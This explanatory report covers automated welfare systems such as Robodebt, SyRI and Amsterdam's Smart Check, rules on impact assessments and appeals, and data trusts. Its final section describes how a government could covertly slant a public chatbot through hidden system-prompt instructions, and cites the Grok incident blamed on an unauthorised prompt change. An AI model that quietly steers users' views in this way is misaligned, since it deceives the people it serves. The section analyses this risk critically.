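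The department had used averaging before, but only in limited cases and often with the person's agreement. Its officers had checked about 20,000 files a year by hand and asked employers for details where necessary. By late 2016 the new system was sending 20,000 notices a week. Recipients had to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier, though the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. To save money, officials left the compliance team's phone number off the letters. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

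Robodebt was not AI in any useful sense, since nothing in it learned from data. The royal commission called it "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, because it could only apply the rules that people had coded. Anyone with a calculator could have checked the sums, but few recipients knew what to check because the debt notices didn't explain the calculation.

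Several public bodies had the chance to stop the scheme. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme in 2017 and reported that it calculated debts accurately. Ministers then used his report to answer critics. Members of the appeals tribunal repeatedly ruled that averaging could not prove a debt, but the department corrected only those cases and continued the scheme. In 2018 a law firm advised in a draft that averaging was unlawful, and officials never asked for a final version. The government stopped using averaging in November 2019, after two people had sued it in the Federal Court.

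The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. In June 2026 a judge approved a further settlement that will pay A$475 million to about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each, though no settlement can compensate those who killed themselves. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that payments were due before the end of 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion. The budget package that contained Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion.

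Few individuals have faced consequences. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) investigated six people whom the royal commission had referred to it, including Scott Morrison, who approved the early plan as a minister and later became prime minister. It made no finding of corruption against him, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* identifies serious corrupt conduct by two officials. One had misled another department in 2015, and the other had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC referred neither for prosecution because a criminal court could not have used key admissions they had made to its investigators.

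### Two Dutch fraud-detection systems

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax office paid parents an allowance towards nursery fees and used a risk model that learned from data to choose which applications its staff should check. One factor in the model was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Most of the damage came later, from people and rules. Officials reclaimed a whole year's allowance over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, and they refused payment plans to parents they considered fraudsters.

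Nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, faced false accusations over six years, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The Dutch government resigned over the affair in 2021. It promised affected parents at least €30,000 each, and the data protection authority fined the tax office €2.75 million for unlawfully using nationality data. A fairer model would have spread the investigations more evenly, but a parent who had forgotten a signature would still have had to repay everything.

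The other system, SyRI (System Risk Indication), let Dutch authorities combine records such as tax, benefits, housing and debt data to flag people for fraud investigation. They used it in poor neighbourhoods. The state told the Hague District Court that SyRI did not learn by itself, but had not disclosed the risk model, so the court could not check this. It is therefore unclear whether SyRI was AI.

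On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, according to the court's summary, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020). The judges agreed with the state that detecting fraud was a "pressing social need". But they found no "fair balance" between that aim and the intrusion on privacy, partly because SyRI was so secretive, as OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* explains. The government did not appeal. The civil-society groups that brought the case did not have to prove that SyRI had wrongly accused anyone, so the ruling could end the system before it caused a scandal like the other two. However, it brought no compensation for people whom SyRI had already flagged.

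### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam knew about these failures when it began designing Smart Check in 2019. Caseworkers read every welfare application in the city and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city hoped a model could flag applications more accurately, so that investigators would examine fewer people and find more errors. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

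Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of machine-learning model that is unusually easy to interpret because it shows how much each factor adds to a score. It used 15 factors, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The developers trained it on 3,400 past investigations. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators.

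The city considered the model fair if it wrongly flagged the same share of each group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the first version on this measure and three others.

| Measure (per cent) | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.58 | 53.04 |
| Share of the group that it wrongly flagged (the city's test) | 13.70 | 17.68 |
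| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.86 | 43.88 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60 | 33.33 |

The first three measures show bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the fourth shows bias against Dutch applicants, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The city's measure is the first row multiplied by the fourth (53.04% × 33.33% = 17.68%). If the city lowered that figure by no longer flagging the weakest non-Dutch cases, the remaining flags would be right more often, and the gap in the last row would grow. If two groups really differ in how often their applications need investigating, no model that makes mistakes can produce equal scores for both groups on all four measures, so someone has to decide which kind of unfairness matters most.

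In tests on recent applications, the model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as it was to wrongly flag someone with a Western one. The developers tried to correct this by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had needed investigating, they gave more weight to those from Western applicants and less to those from non-Western applicants. They did the reverse for applications that had been in order. The gap almost disappeared. In mid-2023, the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications.

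In the pilot, the bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Part of this could be chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged a tenth of the women, the gap would be about 80 women to 66 men wrongly flagged, a difference that could easily arise by chance in a trial this size.

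The model also led to more investigations and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. More than half of the cases in its training data had needed investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of recipients, so the model probably overestimated how many applications needed investigating. A higher threshold for flagging could have fixed that, but the new bias had no such simple cause. In November 2023 the city stopped the project, which had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

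Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, is uneasy about the decision because the city went back to caseworkers, who were biased too. The city's tests had shown that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Amsterdam has promised a report on human bias in the process but has postponed it several times.

The Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients in the city, had wanted to end the experiment much earlier. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't claim it. If such a system made a mistake, someone would usually just get an unnecessary letter, so it would be a much safer system for a city to start with.

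Amsterdam was far more accountable than Australia. It set a test for its model, gave outsiders the model and the results, and stopped when the model failed.

### Impact assessments and public registers

An impact assessment is a written study of whom a system might harm and how the agency will prevent that harm, completed before the system goes live. The EU's AI Act will require one from public bodies that use high-risk AI, which includes systems used to decide who gets public benefits. This requirement was due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to December 2027. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make many older systems comply.

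A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, gave American federal agencies until April 2026 to test their "high-impact" AI and assess its effects, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements. The memorandum does not bind the states, which run many benefit programmes. One state, Michigan, falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud.

These rules apply only to AI, which leaves a gap. The AI Act's definition excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it would not have covered Robodebt. Kate Chaney, an independent member of the Australian parliament, argues in The New Daily's *We said ‘never again’ after Robodebt* (2026) that the same safeguards should apply to simple automation and AI. Robodebt supports her argument, because a false debt is no less harmful when a simple formula produces it.

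Governments have often skipped even basic checks when the law did not require them. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare-fraud model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and France's benefits agency admitted that it had never audited its model for bias. Australia piloted Robodebt, and only about 40% of people in the pilot contacted the department, but the government launched the scheme without properly evaluating the results. Amsterdam completed several assessments and won approval from its data protection officer and Deloitte, but none of this showed how the model would behave in live use. An assessment should therefore include a trial with a stated condition for stopping.

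A public register lists the systems an agency uses and describes what each one does. The AI Act will require public bodies to register their high-risk systems in an EU database, with a non-public section for policing and migration. American agencies publish yearly inventories. Since 2024, British central government departments have had to fill in a template, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, for tools that significantly influence decisions about the public. Compliance was slow at first, and the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 published records in January 2025.

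Even a complete register can mislead. *Researchworthiness*, Smart Check's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, lists the system's impact assessments and marks it "out of use". But the entry, last changed in September 2025, still describes the model as fairer than the existing process and better than staff at choosing cases, and it omits the pilot results that contradicted both claims. Agencies write their own entries and have little reason to publicize failures, so registers would be more useful if agencies also had to publish test results and explain why they dropped a system.

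### Notice, human review and appeal

A register is of little use to people who don't know that software has affected their case. Some Robodebt victims learned of their debts only when a debt collector contacted them. The AI Act will require agencies to tell people when they use high-risk AI to make or support a decision about them, and to explain the system's role on request. The current US memorandum still calls for human review and a way to appeal, but unlike the previous administration's version, it doesn't list notifying people harmed by a decision as a separate minimum duty.

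EU data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. An agency can try to avoid this rule by having an official approve each result. The EU's highest court partly closed that loophole in 2023, when it ruled that producing a score can itself count as a decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. Britain relaxed its version of the rule in 2025 but kept a right to human intervention in most significant automated decisions.

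Human review protects people only if the reviewer has the power and the time to disagree. Australia currently uses the Integrated Assessment Tool to calculate how much support an older person gets at home. An assessor visits the person and enters the answers, but cannot change the result. Chaney writes that even the appeals tribunal can only order a new assessment, and the software then calculates the result again. In October 2026 the Ombudsman found that the health department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The government expects to introduce a review for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a Senate committee wants to go further, with a law that lets assessors override the tool.

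One argument for limiting overrides is that they bring back the inconsistency that a standard formula removes. Two assessors might award different amounts of care to people with the same needs, and Amsterdam's caseworkers showed that human judgement has biases too. An agency can deal with this by asking assessors to explain each override in writing and by checking the pattern of overrides for bias. It would also learn where the formula fails. If assessors keep overriding it for people with dementia, for instance, it probably needs correcting.

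Appeals correct individual decisions, but they are a weak defence against a faulty system because most people never appeal. Those who challenged Robodebt needed confidence, old payslips and some understanding of how the department had calculated the debt. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so a successful appeal did not help other people. When one woman took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge ruled on averaging. An agency can do this repeatedly because cancelling a few debts costs far less than losing the whole scheme.

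The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing important tribunal decisions and giving people a clear path to review. A right of appeal may do little to win people's trust. *Automatically disadvantaged*, published by the Max Planck Society, describes a study of benefit recipients in which offering a right of appeal raised trust in welfare AI only slightly. People should still have one, because they need a way to correct errors whether or not it makes them trust the system.

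### Independent audits

An auditor can look for patterns that no single appeal would reveal, but needs reliable information from the agency. The Ombudsman who examined Robodebt in 2017 was independent, but officials misled him about the legal advice and helped shape his report. The royal commission proposed legally requiring departments to help the Ombudsman, and creating or expanding a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

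iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that the Australian government accepted all the commission's recommendations, at least in principle. NACC says the recommendations on budget procedures and dealings with the Ombudsman are now in place. But Chaney said in April 2026 that Australia still had no audit body and no general law on automated decisions, more than two years after the commission asked for them.

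The AI Act's audit requirements are weaker than its reputation suggests. For most high-risk uses, including welfare, the developer checks its own system against the rules, although regulators can investigate later. The American memorandum calls for a reviewer who did not work on the system but who may belong to the same agency.

An audit in Amsterdam showed how outsiders can test a system without seeing anyone's private file. Lighthouse Reports designed the tests, and the city ran them on its own computers and gave the journalists only totals for each group. The journalists had to trust those figures, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results. A public auditor with a legal right to enter the building and run the tests would not have to trust the city in the same way.

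### Trade secrets

When an agency buys a system, the supplier may claim that the system's workings are a trade secret. Dutch authorities have cited intellectual property and privacy to withhold nearly all their welfare-fraud algorithms from journalists, according to Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023). Rotterdam eventually shared the outline of its algorithm and accidentally released the training data, which helped reporters show that age, sex and marital status affected people's scores.

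Secrecy about how a system works can make an appeal impossible. Houston's school district used a private company's statistical model to rate its teachers and dismissed some of them partly because of their scores. The company kept its formula secret, so teachers could not check their scores. In 2017 a federal judge let their claim of unfair procedure go ahead. He reasoned that the company could keep its secret, but that the district might then have to stop using the scores in dismissals. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

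Europe's highest court took a different approach in a 2025 credit-scoring case, ruling that a company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the affected person may see. The same procedure could also address officials' fear that publishing their fraud indicators would help fraudsters, because a judge can examine the indicators in private. If the Dutch state had shown SyRI's model to the court in this way, the judges could at least have established what it was.

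An agency has the most power to prevent such disputes before it signs a contract. The testing rights described in the previous section belong to the government, so they help a claimant only if the contract also lets the agency share the results with an appeals tribunal and an independent auditor. The supplier should also have to keep each version of the system that influenced a decision, or hand over a copy. Otherwise, nobody may be able to repeat the calculation by the time an appeal is heard.

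Open models make it easier to examine a disputed decision. If an agency keeps the model, its instructions to the model and the affected person's data, an expert can rerun the case years later, change one fact and see whether the result changes. With a closed model, the supplier may have retired the version the agency used. Tools that governments build themselves can have the same problem if they run on a closed model. Privacy International points out that Consult, a tool the British government built to sort responses to its consultations, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

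Publishing a model doesn't reveal the threshold an agency has chosen or the penalty that follows, and either can do more harm than the model. Officials chose Amsterdam's threshold of 0.56 and the Dutch tax office's practice of reclaiming a whole year's allowance. Robodebt had no supplier's secret to protect, so the department could have printed the calculation on every debt notice, and many recipients would have spotted the mistake at once.

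## Can people hold their data in trust and set terms for its use in AI?

The people whose records were used in Robodebt and SyRI had no say in how officials combined those records. A data trust would involve people earlier, when someone first asks to use data about them. Independent trustees would decide who may use the data, for what purpose and at what price, and they would have to put the interests of the people it describes ahead of those of any company or ministry.

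### How a trust works, and why data is an awkward fit

A legal trust separates control of an asset from the benefit of it. The settlor puts the asset into the trust, the trustee manages it, and the beneficiary gains from it. For example, a grandmother might leave a house to a solicitor to rent out until her grandson turns 21. The solicitor then controls the house but must manage it for the grandson's benefit.

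The solicitor owes the grandson undivided loyalty, which is stricter than an ordinary duty to take reasonable care. She may charge for her work, but she may not profit from the trust or let her own interests compete with his. If he takes her to court, she must show that she acted properly. Delacroix and Lawrence, in *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019), argue that people need this level of protection because companies can build a detailed picture of someone from facts that each seem trivial.

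Unlike a house, data can be copied, and a trustee who holds one copy cannot control the others. English law is also reluctant to treat information as property. In a 1978 case about an exam paper, a court ruled that confidential information was not property.

Delacroix and Lawrence would put rights into the trust instead of data. Trusts already hold rights. Money in a trust's bank account, for example, is legally a claim against the bank. Members would pool the rights that European data protection law gives them, such as the rights to see their data, move it elsewhere or have it erased. They would usually be both the settlors, who put the rights into the trust, and the beneficiaries. The trustees would use the rights on their behalf against any company that held a copy of their data.

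These rights have gaps. The right to move data covers only what a person has provided, so it doesn't cover a credit score that a bank has calculated. A company can refuse to erase data if it has an overriding legitimate reason to keep it. In 2019 Delacroix and Lawrence thought lawmakers would have to act before people could hand these rights to a trustee. The EU's Data Governance Act of 2022 did not establish that they can, because it describes data protection rights as personal and says that people cannot waive them. The Data Trusts Initiative, a programme set up to develop the idea, has pointed out that in countries where people have no rights over data about them, they have nothing to pool.

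The duty of loyalty also limits who can be a trustee. The American law professor Jack Balkin has proposed that online companies accept some fiduciary duties towards their users, like the loyalty a lawyer owes a client. Delacroix and Lawrence object that a company can't put its users first while its shareholders expect it to make as much as possible from those users' data. They compare such a company to a doctor who earns commission on the drugs she prescribes.

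People often use "data trust" for arrangements that work differently. A data commons is a shared resource whose users follow common rules. A data cooperative belongs to its members, who usually have one vote each. In a state data library, a government gives researchers or companies access to records it already holds.

| Arrangement | Who decides on access | Whom the decision-makers serve | Example |
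|---|---|---|---|
| Data trust | Independent trustees | The beneficiaries | UK Biobank comes close |
| Data commons | The community, through shared rules | Everyone who uses the resource | Common Voice |
| Data cooperative | Members or the board they elect | The members | MIDATA, for health data in Switzerland |
| State data library | Officials and ministers | The public, through the government | Britain's National Data Library |

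Data trusts and cooperatives can overlap. Delacroix and Lawrence would let a trust's founding terms require the trustees to consult members constantly, which would make the trust much like a cooperative with stricter duties.

### From a government review to three pilots

The term entered British policy with a different purpose. In 2017 Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti reviewed the AI industry for the UK government and recommended data trusts as a way for organisations to share their data with AI developers on standard terms, so that each pair would not have to negotiate from scratch. The people described by the data were not parties to these agreements, and Delacroix and Lawrence doubt that such a framework has anything in common with a legal trust.

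Standard terms can still be useful. HiLo, for example, uses data from around 3,500 ships to warn the shipping industry about safety risks, according to *Data trusts in 2020* (Hardinges, 2020). Shipowners have a common interest in avoiding accidents, so they need less protection from one another than patients need from a company that wants their records.

The government paid the Open Data Institute (ODI), a non-profit organisation in London, to test Hall and Pesenti's idea. The ODI defined a data trust in 2018 as "a legal structure that provides independent stewardship of data". Its three pilots ran from December 2018 to March 2019 and covered illegal wildlife trade, food waste and public services in the London borough of Greenwich, according to the Open Data Institute. Out-Law, a legal news service run by a firm that advised on the pilots, reports that the wildlife project looked at sharing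 video and sound recordings from the wild. In Greenwich, the participation charity Involve asked Londoners about their hopes and fears for a trust that would collect data from heat sensors in homes, as it describes in Involve's *Could "data trusts" increase trust in data?*

The project's four months allowed time to design a trust, but not to see how one would work in practice when a powerful applicant wanted something its members disliked. The project's lawyers also advised that trust law was unsuitable, largely because data could not be a trust's property. The Open Data Institute accepted this advice, and its summary, *Data trusts could be a useful way of increasing access to data*, states that data trusts "are not legal trusts".

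In 2020 the ODI changed its definition to "independent, fiduciary stewardship of data", which adds the duty of loyalty but drops the legal structure. Hardinges, who led this work, argues that other legal forms can impose the same duty. His example is the National Trust, which looks after land and historic houses in Britain. It began as a non-profit company and is now a charity.

He is right that a company or charity can promise loyalty. But a beneficiary of a legal trust can take the trustee to court for breaking that promise, whereas a contract usually protects only those who signed it. This was one of many weaknesses in the best-known attempt to create a data trust, which had the backing of a company rather than the people it would cover.

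### The Toronto plan

In 2017 Waterfront Toronto, a non-profit corporation created by the Canadian, Ontario and city governments, chose Sidewalk Labs to help develop Quayside, a 12-acre site by the lake. Sidewalk Labs, which belonged to Google's parent company, Alphabet, wanted to build a district with sensors throughout that would, for example, adjust traffic lights to the traffic and manage energy use. Goodman and Powles, in *Urbanism Under Google*, criticise the partners for keeping many of the most important features from public view for the first 18 months.

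Residents and local companies wanted to know who would own the data. People who walk past a camera can't give meaningful consent, and people feared that Google would be watching them. Sidewalk Labs promised not to sell personal information or use it for advertising. In October 2018 it also proposed that nobody, including Sidewalk Labs, should own data collected in the physical environment, and that an independent "civic data trust" should control it.

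The trust would have governed what the company called "urban data". Sidewalk Labs' *Digital Governance Proposals for DSAP Consultation* (2018) defines this as data collected in streets, parks and private spaces open to the public, such as shops and lobbies, regardless of who collects it or whether it identifies anyone. Anyone who wanted to collect or use it would first have had to file an assessment of the risks and benefits. An applicant who wanted to count cars without recording number plates, and to publish the results, could often have certified the project herself. A company that wanted to install cameras or keep the data to itself would have needed the trust's approval. Once the data no longer identified anyone, it would normally have been free for all to use.

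This plan went further than Canadian privacy law, which covers only personal information. Data about groups can also harm people, for instance if a shop or an insurer uses it to avoid a poor neighbourhood. Ontario's privacy commissioner, Brian Beamish, called the attempt to go beyond the law's minimum "a laudable objective".

In its detailed proposal of June 2019, Sidewalk Labs renamed the body the Urban Data Trust and stated that it was not a trust in the legal sense. It would have been a non-profit with a five-member board and the power to charge fees, audit projects and remove sensors. By then Sidewalk Labs wanted its rules to cover 190 acres, almost 16 times the original site.

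Beamish set out the strongest objections that September in *Sidewalk Labs’ Proposal* (2019), a letter from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario. Toronto's elected government would have needed permission from a non-profit to collect data on its own streets. No independent body would have reviewed the trust's decisions, so the only remedy would have been to go to court. Residents might not have been able to do even that, because they would not have been parties to the contracts between the trust and the companies it approved.

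The plan also left out some of the most revealing data. Information that people gave to an app or website counted as "transaction data", which the trust would not govern. Beamish gave the example of a travel app for planning and paying for journeys. It could record everywhere a person went in the district, but the trust would probably not have reviewed it.

The definition also covered harmless activities. Scassa (2020) notes in *Designing Data Governance for Data Sharing* that a community group counting park visitors with an app would have needed approval, as would an environmentalist measuring air quality. Scassa, a law professor, sat on Waterfront Toronto's digital advisory panel but wrote in her own name. The panel complained in its *DSAP Preliminary Commentary* (2019) that the plan was too vague about critical parts of its digital proposals.

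Others objected to the project as a whole. Ann Cavoukian, a former Ontario privacy commissioner, resigned as an adviser to Sidewalk Labs in October 2018 because the company would not guarantee that other firms would remove identifying details from data when they collected it. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association sued Waterfront Toronto and all three governments in April 2019. Local technology companies feared that Sidewalk Labs would shut them out, and many people wanted the data to stay in Canada.

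Waterfront Toronto's *Plan Development Agreement Threshold Issues* (29 October 2019) set out the conditions for continuing the project. Sidewalk Labs had to give up the Urban Data Trust and the term "urban data". Existing law would govern the data, Waterfront Toronto would take the lead on privacy, and personal information would stay in Canada. The company agreed, and the project shrank back to the original 12 acres. On 7 May 2020 Sidewalk Labs abandoned the project, blaming economic uncertainty during the pandemic.

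The trust failed more than six months before the project did, and for different reasons. Scassa argues that Sidewalk Labs designed the trust alone, before anyone had settled who controlled which data, although the people with an interest in the data should have designed it together. The company had also avoided any plan that needed new legislation, even though legislation might have given the trust real powers and residents a right to complain. Ontario has since changed its law to let bodies outside government manage data from several sources. The Toronto Region Board of Trade had suggested the simpler solution of putting the public library in charge.

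### What has worked in practice

People can build a large public dataset by giving their data away, as volunteers have done for Common Voice, which Mozilla started in 2017. They record themselves reading sentences aloud, and others check the recordings. By 2024 the collection had more than 30,000 hours of speech in over 120 languages, many of which commercial speech software handled badly or not at all. Mozilla put the recordings in the public domain, so start-ups and large companies such as Google can use them on the same terms, and nobody can charge them or refuse them access. Nvidia gave the project $1.5 million in 2021, though it could have used the recordings without paying.

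Mozilla has since become more interested in giving contributors control. In 2025 it opened the Mozilla Data Collective, a platform where communities can share datasets under terms they choose.

UK Biobank is a successful example of independent control over sensitive data. It holds genetic data, samples and health information from about 500,000 volunteers, who joined aged 40 to 69. The Open Data Institute's *What is a data trust?* cites it as an existing case of fiduciary stewardship because it is a charitable company whose directors are also charity trustees. Scientists anywhere can apply to use the data for health research in the public interest, for a fee towards costs. Researchers used records from about 400,000 participants to train Delphi-2M, a model published in 2025 that estimates a person's risk of more than 1,000 diseases.

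Charity trustees must serve the charity's purpose, which here is to improve public health, so the volunteers are not beneficiaries in the way the grandson is. Volunteers also have no vote on the trustees' decisions. This mattered in 2023, when the Observer reported that UK Biobank had shared data with insurance companies despite earlier assurances. The charity replied that it had provided only de-identified data for approved health research. Participants who disagree can withdraw, but only individually.

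Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has far less data than Mozilla but has kept more control over it. In 2018 it asked Māori speakers to record phrases in their language, and about 2,500 people contributed some 310 hours of speech in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to build its own speech recognition system, which by 2024 transcribed Māori with a reported 92% accuracy. It acts as a guardian of the recordings, not their owner, and its licence allows only uses that benefit Māori. Te Hiku has refused requests for the data from large technology companies.

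Te Hiku has no trust deed that lets people who contributed recordings sue it, but its staff live among those people and would find it hard to ignore them. A trust with members all over a country would need formal rules to be as accountable to them.

The EU tried to encourage donations of data through a public register. Since September 2023, non-profit organisations that collect data for the common good have been able to register as "data altruism" organisations if they meet conditions on independence, transparency and record-keeping. In mid-2024 the register listed only one, a Spanish association called DATALOG. Registered organisations can use a logo but must do a good deal of paperwork, and they get no money or new legal power over companies that hold data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed cutting the paperwork and moving the scheme into another law.

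Britain's National Data Library is a state project with no independent trustees. The Labour Party promised it in its 2024 election manifesto, and in January 2025 the government agreed to find at least five valuable public datasets to open to AI researchers. Ministers describe the library as a way to connect databases that departments already hold, rather than a single store. In early 2026 it still consisted largely of pilot projects. It could give researchers access to far more data than any voluntary trust, because people must give their details to the tax office. Citizens can hold the government to account for it only through Parliament, the courts and the data protection regulator.

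### Whether pooling gives people bargaining power

Supporters of data trusts compare them to trade unions. One person who refuses to share her data makes no difference to an AI company, but a million people who refuse together might. Whether this works depends on what the company can do without their data.

The most a developer will pay a data trust depends on what else the developer could use. Suppose a model trained on the trust's data would be worth *V* to the developer, while one trained on the best available substitute would be worth *U*, and the substitute would cost *s*. The developer will pay the trust at most *V* − *U* + *s*. If *V* is £10 million, *U* is £9.5 million and *s* is £200,000, the limit is £700,000. A trust with 100,000 members could get each of them at most £7, before deducting its own costs. If there were no substitute and the developer could not build the model without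 the trust, the limit would be £10 million, or £100 each.

Most everyday data is closer to the £7 case or worse. A language model needs a vast amount of ordinary text, and one group's messages are much like another's. Google reportedly agreed in 2024 to pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its users' posts. That was less than a dollar a year for each of the site's roughly 73 million daily users, and it went to Reddit rather than to the people who wrote the posts. A trust would have to withhold a huge amount of text to get even that much.

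A trust that refuses to share its members' data may not protect them. A model that has learned from other people's shopping and health records can make good guesses about someone who kept hers private. Delacroix and Lawrence want people to choose among many competing trusts, which would protect members from bad trustees. But competition would weaken the trusts' bargaining position, because a developer that one trust refused could go to another.

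If the developer already has a copy, *U* equals *V* and *s* is zero, so the trust can charge nothing for past data. Te Hiku Media faced this problem in 2022, when OpenAI released its speech model Whisper. The company listed 1,381 hours of audio labelled as Māori in the training data, more than four times what Te Hiku had collected. Some of the labels may be wrong, because software had sorted the audio by language. Still, Te Hiku's refusal to share its own recordings had not kept Māori out of commercial models. The developers of Apertus voluntarily removed text from websites that objected to AI training, even from old copies.

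The union comparison works much better for data that is scarce, expensive to collect and kept up to date. UK Biobank has followed its volunteers for well over a decade, and a rival could not recreate those years of data however much it spent. Four drug companies helped to pay for a £200 million project to read the volunteers' whole genomes in return for nine months of exclusive access to the results. Other approved researchers could use them after that. This was a good deal for public research, and trustees with less valuable data would have struggled to get it.

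Refusing to share data can also work against a government. In 2021, England's health service announced plans to collect patients' records from family doctors. More than a million people opted out within a few months, and ministers postponed the scheme. The patients had no trust to organise them, but they had a simple way to opt out before anyone had copied the records.

Pooling may be more useful for enforcing rights than for setting prices. Delacroix and Lawrence cite a study of people who asked organisations for the data held on them. Many organisations gave inadequate answers, and some large ones reported that they had never received such a request. Trustees could make the law harder to ignore by sending 100,000 requests at once and taking the worst offenders to a regulator. This would help even members whose data has no commercial value.

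People who mainly want a share of AI's profits would do better with a tax than with a data trust. Senator Sanders's bill starts from a similar belief, that AI companies owe their wealth to what millions of people have written and made, but his plan would not depend on people being able to withhold their data.

### One request, from application to withdrawal

Suppose 100,000 people with diabetes have given the trustees of a data trust control over their eye scans and medical records. A start-up wants to use them to train a model that can detect damage to the retina before it affects a patient's sight.

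The trustees first compare the request with the purposes their members have approved. If the start-up also sells risk scores to insurers and the trust's terms forbid that, they must refuse, however much it offers. A trustee who owns shares in the start-up must stay out of the decision. If the purpose is acceptable, the trustees can still ask the start-up to accept less data, for example with postcodes or exact dates of birth removed.

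Next they negotiate the terms. They could charge a fee, or ask for free use of the finished model in public hospitals, which members with diabetes might value more than a few pounds each. Where the model is trained matters at least as much. If the trust sends the start-up a copy of the data, it has to rely on a contract to stop further use. If the start-up instead has to work on computers the trust controls, the trustees can see what it does and check what it takes away. UK Biobank has moved from letting researchers download data to having them work on its own online platform, though that platform runs on Amazon's cloud. A small trust could use a public supercomputer if it won time on one.

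Until training starts, the trustees can revoke access simply by closing the start-up's account, which leaves it with none of the data. After training, only retraining can reliably remove what the model has learned from a patient's scans, as with personal data in Apertus. Withdrawing consent under European data protection law doesn't undo the training, because it doesn't make earlier use of the data unlawful.

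Engineers can reduce the retraining needed after a withdrawal if they plan for it. One method divides the training data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers. When one patient leaves, only the model that used her scans needs retraining, which takes about a twentieth of the computation needed to retrain them all. The saving shrinks quickly as more people leave. If 20 patients withdraw in the same month, they will on average affect 1 − (19/20)²⁰, or 64%, of the parts, so the start-up has to retrain about 13 of the 20 models. Each model also learns from less data, which can make the combined answers less accurate.

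A contract could instead require the start-up to retire the model after two years and train the next one only on the records of people who are still members. Members who left would wait up to two years for their withdrawal to take full effect, but the start-up could plan for the cost. If the start-up broke its terms, the trustees could ask a court to order it to delete the model. The Federal Trade Commission, an American regulator, set some precedent for this in 2021, when it made the photo-app company Everalbum delete facial recognition models built with users' pictures because the company had misled users about how it would use the pictures.

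Deletion works only if the start-up has not published the parameters. A fully open model also requires publishing the training data, which would let strangers keep copies of the patients' scans permanently. A trust that promises its members a meaningful right to withdraw therefore can't supply data for a fully open model, and its trustees have to tell both the members and the developer this before training begins.

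## What would keep a public AI system independent of the government of the day?

A data trust can refuse a minister's request for its members' records, but a government that ran a popular chatbot would already hold whatever people typed into it. It could also change the answers they received. Schlag (2026), in *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*, warns that whoever serves a model sees every query, and whoever trains it decides its values and refusals. Schlag was writing about foreign suppliers, but both points apply equally to a domestic government.

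Ministers could slant a public AI system's answers without ordering outright lies. An operator can place hidden instructions, known as a system prompt, in front of every conversation. One sentence in the system prompt could make a model list a new policy's benefits before its faults, or avoid mentioning a scandal. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. People noticed because the change was so crude. A subtle change would be harder to catch because each chatbot user sees only their own set of answers, whereas everyone who buys a newspaper sees the same front page.

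People's conversations with a public assistant may reveal more about them than their tax files. A civil servant who wanted to expose wrongdoing might ask the assistant how whistleblower law works, and her department could find out before she had told anyone. A government could also close the accounts of journalists or protest groups, which would be a minor nuisance today but a serious penalty if schools and job centres came to rely on the service.

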